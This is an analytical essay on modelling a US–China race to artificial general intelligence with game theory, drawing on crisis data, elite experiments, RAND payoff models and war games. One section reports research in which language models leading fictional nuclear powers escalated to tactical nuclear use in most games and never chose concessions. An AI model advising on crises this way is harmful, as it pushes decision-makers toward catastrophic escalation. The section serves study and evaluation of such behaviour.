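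That fit doesn't establish that states choose very precisely, because a model with this many explanatory variables can fit 58 crises closely and still predict new ones much less accurately. Even accurate predictions of new crises would show only that the noise was small compared with the estimated payoffs in that kind of crisis.

Oddly, potential attackers were more likely to attack when the defender had a formal alliance with the threatened state. This may be because a state expects an allied defender to fight, so it starts such a crisis only if it is already willing to go to war. The data don't include states that considered making a threat but decided against it. A study of AI races could have the same gap, since a government that quietly decided against a crash programme might leave no public evidence of that decision.

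States in the model also cannot learn, because each moves only once. *Strategic interaction and interstate crises* describes a Bayesian version of quantal response in which states learn about each other's private characteristics, such as resolve, from each other's actions. That version would suit a long AI race better, but it would need a record of several moves by the same governments in comparable circumstances.

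### Do experienced policymakers reason further ahead?

Experiments might measure depth of reasoning more directly if experienced elites took part. In their review *The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making*, Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor (2013) point out that most studies use university students. They conclude that highly experienced elites are more likely to decide as rational models assume, and probably have more strategic skill.

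A 2014 experiment by the same researchers, with Brad LeVeck and James Fowler, complicates this. The participants were 102 policy and business leaders with an average of 21 years of relevant experience. One player proposed how to split some money, and if the other rejected the offer, neither got anything. The leaders rejected low offers more often than students did. If we assumed players cared only about money, we would have to call the leaders noisier than the students. More likely, the leaders cared about fairness or were used to holding out for better terms.

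Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues tested strategic reasoning in 92 American policy elites and 509 students. Those who were better at anticipating other people's moves were more willing to ratify a trade agreement. Depth of reasoning may therefore matter for policy, but this result doesn't show that elites reason more deeply.

In the guessing games that Camerer and colleagues analysed, a group of 20 chief executives averaged only about one step of reasoning, while students at Caltech, which selects for mathematical ability, averaged about three. Chief executives aren't diplomats, and a number-guessing game is very different from diplomacy, but the evidence doesn't support giving governments a higher reasoning depth in a model just because their members are experienced. Experience seems more likely to help in the kind of bargaining where people acquired it.

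*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, describes crisis games played in early 2023 by people with at least ten years of national security experience. The organisers randomly varied what players knew about how far a rival great power had adopted AI. This had no observable effect on strategy. The players may not have thought much about how AI would change the rival's decisions, or they may have thought about it and concluded that their own best move was the same. There were also few games, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

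### The payoffs of a US–China race

Even if we knew the noise and depth for governments, we would still need a payoff table. RAND, an American research organisation, has published two attempts to model a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all important tasks.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), each country chooses between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. Two countries with the same strategy are equally likely to get it first. A baseline country facing an accelerating one has a smaller chance, which we can call w. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

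Accelerating improves a country's expected prize by

G = (0.5 − w)(A − B)

whatever its rival does. If the rival also accelerates, this improvement costs nothing extra, because both countries are paying c already. If the rival chooses the baseline, it costs c. As Abraham and colleagues show, the game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when G is greater than c and a coordination game when G is less than c.

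Suppose a country believes its rival will choose the baseline with probability x. The country's advantage from choosing the baseline too is cx − G. If the rival chooses at random, x is 1/2, so the advantage is positive only if c is more than 2G. Below that threshold, quantal response, followed along the principal branch, and level-k with a random level-0 both select mutual acceleration. By this new calculation, the danger has to be twice as large for either method to select restraint as it does for restraint to be a Nash equilibrium.

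The next table shows how much the results depend on the other assumptions. A is 100 throughout, and the figures are new calculations from the published payoffs.

| Assumptions | Restraint is an equilibrium when c is above | Both methods pick restraint when c is above |
|---|---|---|
| B = 40, w = 0.3 | 12 | 24 |
| Second place is worth more: B = 80, w = 0.3 | 4 | 8 |
| Accelerating barely helps: B = 40, w = 0.45 | 3 | 6 |
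| Accelerating nearly decides the race: B = 40, w = 0.1 | 24 | 48 |

With the assumptions in the first row and c = 20, noise removes the restrained equilibrium if λ is below about 0.34. To tell whether governments are more precise than that, we would have to express their precision on a payoff scale where winning AGI is worth 100.

Abraham and colleagues also present a version with repeated rounds, which needs five more numbers. One is the chance that nobody develops AGI in a given round, and the other four are the returns on AI in the meantime. If that chance is 90%, a race includes nine such rounds on average, so small returns add up. With c = 20 and the first row's other values, restraint stops being an equilibrium if accelerating against a restrained rival earns more than 0.89 extra per round, less than 1% of the prize. (This is another new calculation, for countries that commit to one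 strategy.)

They list many ways their assumptions could fail. For example, the danger might be greater if both countries accelerate than if only one does. Suppose the cost is 20 with one accelerating country and 35 with two. A country facing an accelerating rival then avoids a cost of 15 by holding back, and gives up only 12. With these costs, holding back becomes the best response to either action, so mutual restraint is the only equilibrium.

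Experts disagree on whether c is positive. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. That would reduce c and might make it negative, a possibility Abraham and colleagues consider implausible.

Researchers also disagree about what the countries can do. In the first model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), both countries sabotage each other in equilibrium, although cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse, while adding the accumulated risks of misuse and loss of control could make cooperation possible. But *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*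 argues that a threat of sabotage isn't credible, because neither country could carry it out effectively without nuclear weapons. A modeller who agrees would drop sabotage from the options, which would also change the behaviour of a level-0 player who chooses at random.

The two governments may also perceive different payoffs. Suppose G is 12 for both countries, but one believes that c is 10 and the other believes it is 30. The first country accelerates whatever it expects its rival to do. The second holds back if it reasons at level 1 and assumes its rival chooses at random, since half of 30 is more than 12. In Nash equilibrium, the second country foresees the first's choice and accelerates too. Abraham and colleagues avoid this complication by assuming that both countries have the same information and perceptions.

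Past policy is of little help in choosing between these tables. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and published an AI action plan in July 2025, but both decisions served several aims, and there are too few like them to fit a model. The Cold War provides more cases, but many of them concern a different decision. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* distinguishes between building nuclear weapons, which can be a prisoner's dilemma, and using them, which is a stag hunt if each side could retaliate after an attack. Deterrence crises are mostly evidence about the use of force, whereas an AI race is about building, at least until someone threatens sabotage.

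### War games as a substitute

Since governments have never finished an AGI race, analysts ask experienced people to act one out. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises set just after the development of an AGI. Participants who thought that AGI gave a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would have required the US government to bypass its usual procedures. The advice also depended on how much time participants thought they had. Both findings suggest that participants disagreed because they pictured different payoffs, which would explain the disagreement without assuming that some reasoned further than others or made more mistakes.

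λ would be hard to estimate from such war games. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, war games usually have few runs and many uncontrolled variables, and they give players an unrealistically strong bias towards action. In an AI race model, that bias would look like a preference for racing. An analyst who fitted λ to the players' choices without allowing for this bias could get almost any value, or fail to get an estimate at all.

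War games are better for finding out how people reach a decision. War on the Rocks recommends using the post-game discussion to draw out the players' reasoning. Analysts could also record what team members say to each other during play, as Wang and colleagues did with messages between teammates in guessing games. The recordings would show whether a team asked what its rival expected it to do, and what it assumed about a rival that wasn't thinking strategically. Modellers could then at least base level-0 on something officials have said.

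### Language models in nuclear crises

Language models can play far more often than officials can. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers through 21 crises and 329 turns. In each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

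At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After one side took a nuclear action, which could be as mild as an alert, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The rules explain some of this aggression. In each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, describing one as unpredictable with a high tolerance for risk. But each model played both leaders, and the models differed in style whichever leader they played.

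GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and won six of eight when there was one. By a new calculation, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time if deadlines made no difference and the games were independent. Its behaviour changed more clearly than its results did, as its median peak on the escalation scale rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, out of 1,000. Deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate their effect from the story's. If governments responded to deadlines in this way, a value of λ estimated from an early, open-ended stage of an AI race would be of little use near the end.

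Payne's design is useful for studying beliefs because the models had to predict their rival's move before choosing their own. Quantal response equilibrium assumes that such predictions are right on average. GPT-5.2 underestimated its rivals' escalation by 43 points on average, Gemini overestimated it by 55, and Claude was off by 6, so two of the three models violated this assumption. Estimating λ would also require payoffs, and Payne never told the models how much a victory was worth compared with the destruction it caused.

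Some of the noise came from the simulation itself, which sometimes replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one. The rival couldn't tell that this was an accident. Two of GPT-5.2's choices, a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign, became all-out nuclear war this way. Payne chose how often accidents happened, so the simulation can show how leaders might react to an accident but not how likely one is.

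None of this evidence shows how a government would behave. Payne argues that simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. Payne cites a comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis scenario, and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Payne's simulations are more direct evidence about the advice governments might get from such models, though newer models have already replaced the three used.

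### Borrowing numbers from crises and experiments

A modeller who borrows no parameters and uses Nash equilibrium is still making an assumption, because Nash equilibrium amounts to setting λ to infinity. No study of crises or elites supports that value. Crisis data come from governments that risked war, and experiments with elites involve the kind of people who would advise on an AI race. Even a rough estimate from either source might be closer to the truth than assuming that states always choose their best response.

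But the crisis studies report no λ, only payoffs in units of noise. Suppose one of them found that keeping an ally was worth 2 such units. To apply this to an AI race, we would have to decide how much accelerating is worth compared with keeping the ally. If it is worth five times as much, the advantage is 10 units and, by the same formula as the defender's choice, the government almost always accelerates. If it is worth half as much, the advantage is 1 unit and the government accelerates 76% of the time. The prediction depends almost entirely on this comparison, which can't be estimated from crisis data.

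Estimates of reasoning depth from experiments are no easier to apply to states. A person's level often changes from one kind of game to another, and experiments have given mixed results on whether leaders reason further than students. These objections seem stronger than the case for using experimental estimates, at least for specific values. The crisis data do support a more general assumption that governments anticipate each other's replies without being sure of them.

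Governments could also aim for conditions in which the exact values matter less. In the one-shot RAND game, both methods favor restraint whenever c is more than twice G, at any positive λ and at every level above 0, if level-0 players choose at random. With A = 100, B = 40, w = 0.3 and c = 20, G is 12, so the condition fails. If the countries agreed that the winner would transfer 10 units of its gains to the loser, G would fall to 8 and the condition would hold, as long as each country trusted the other to pay.
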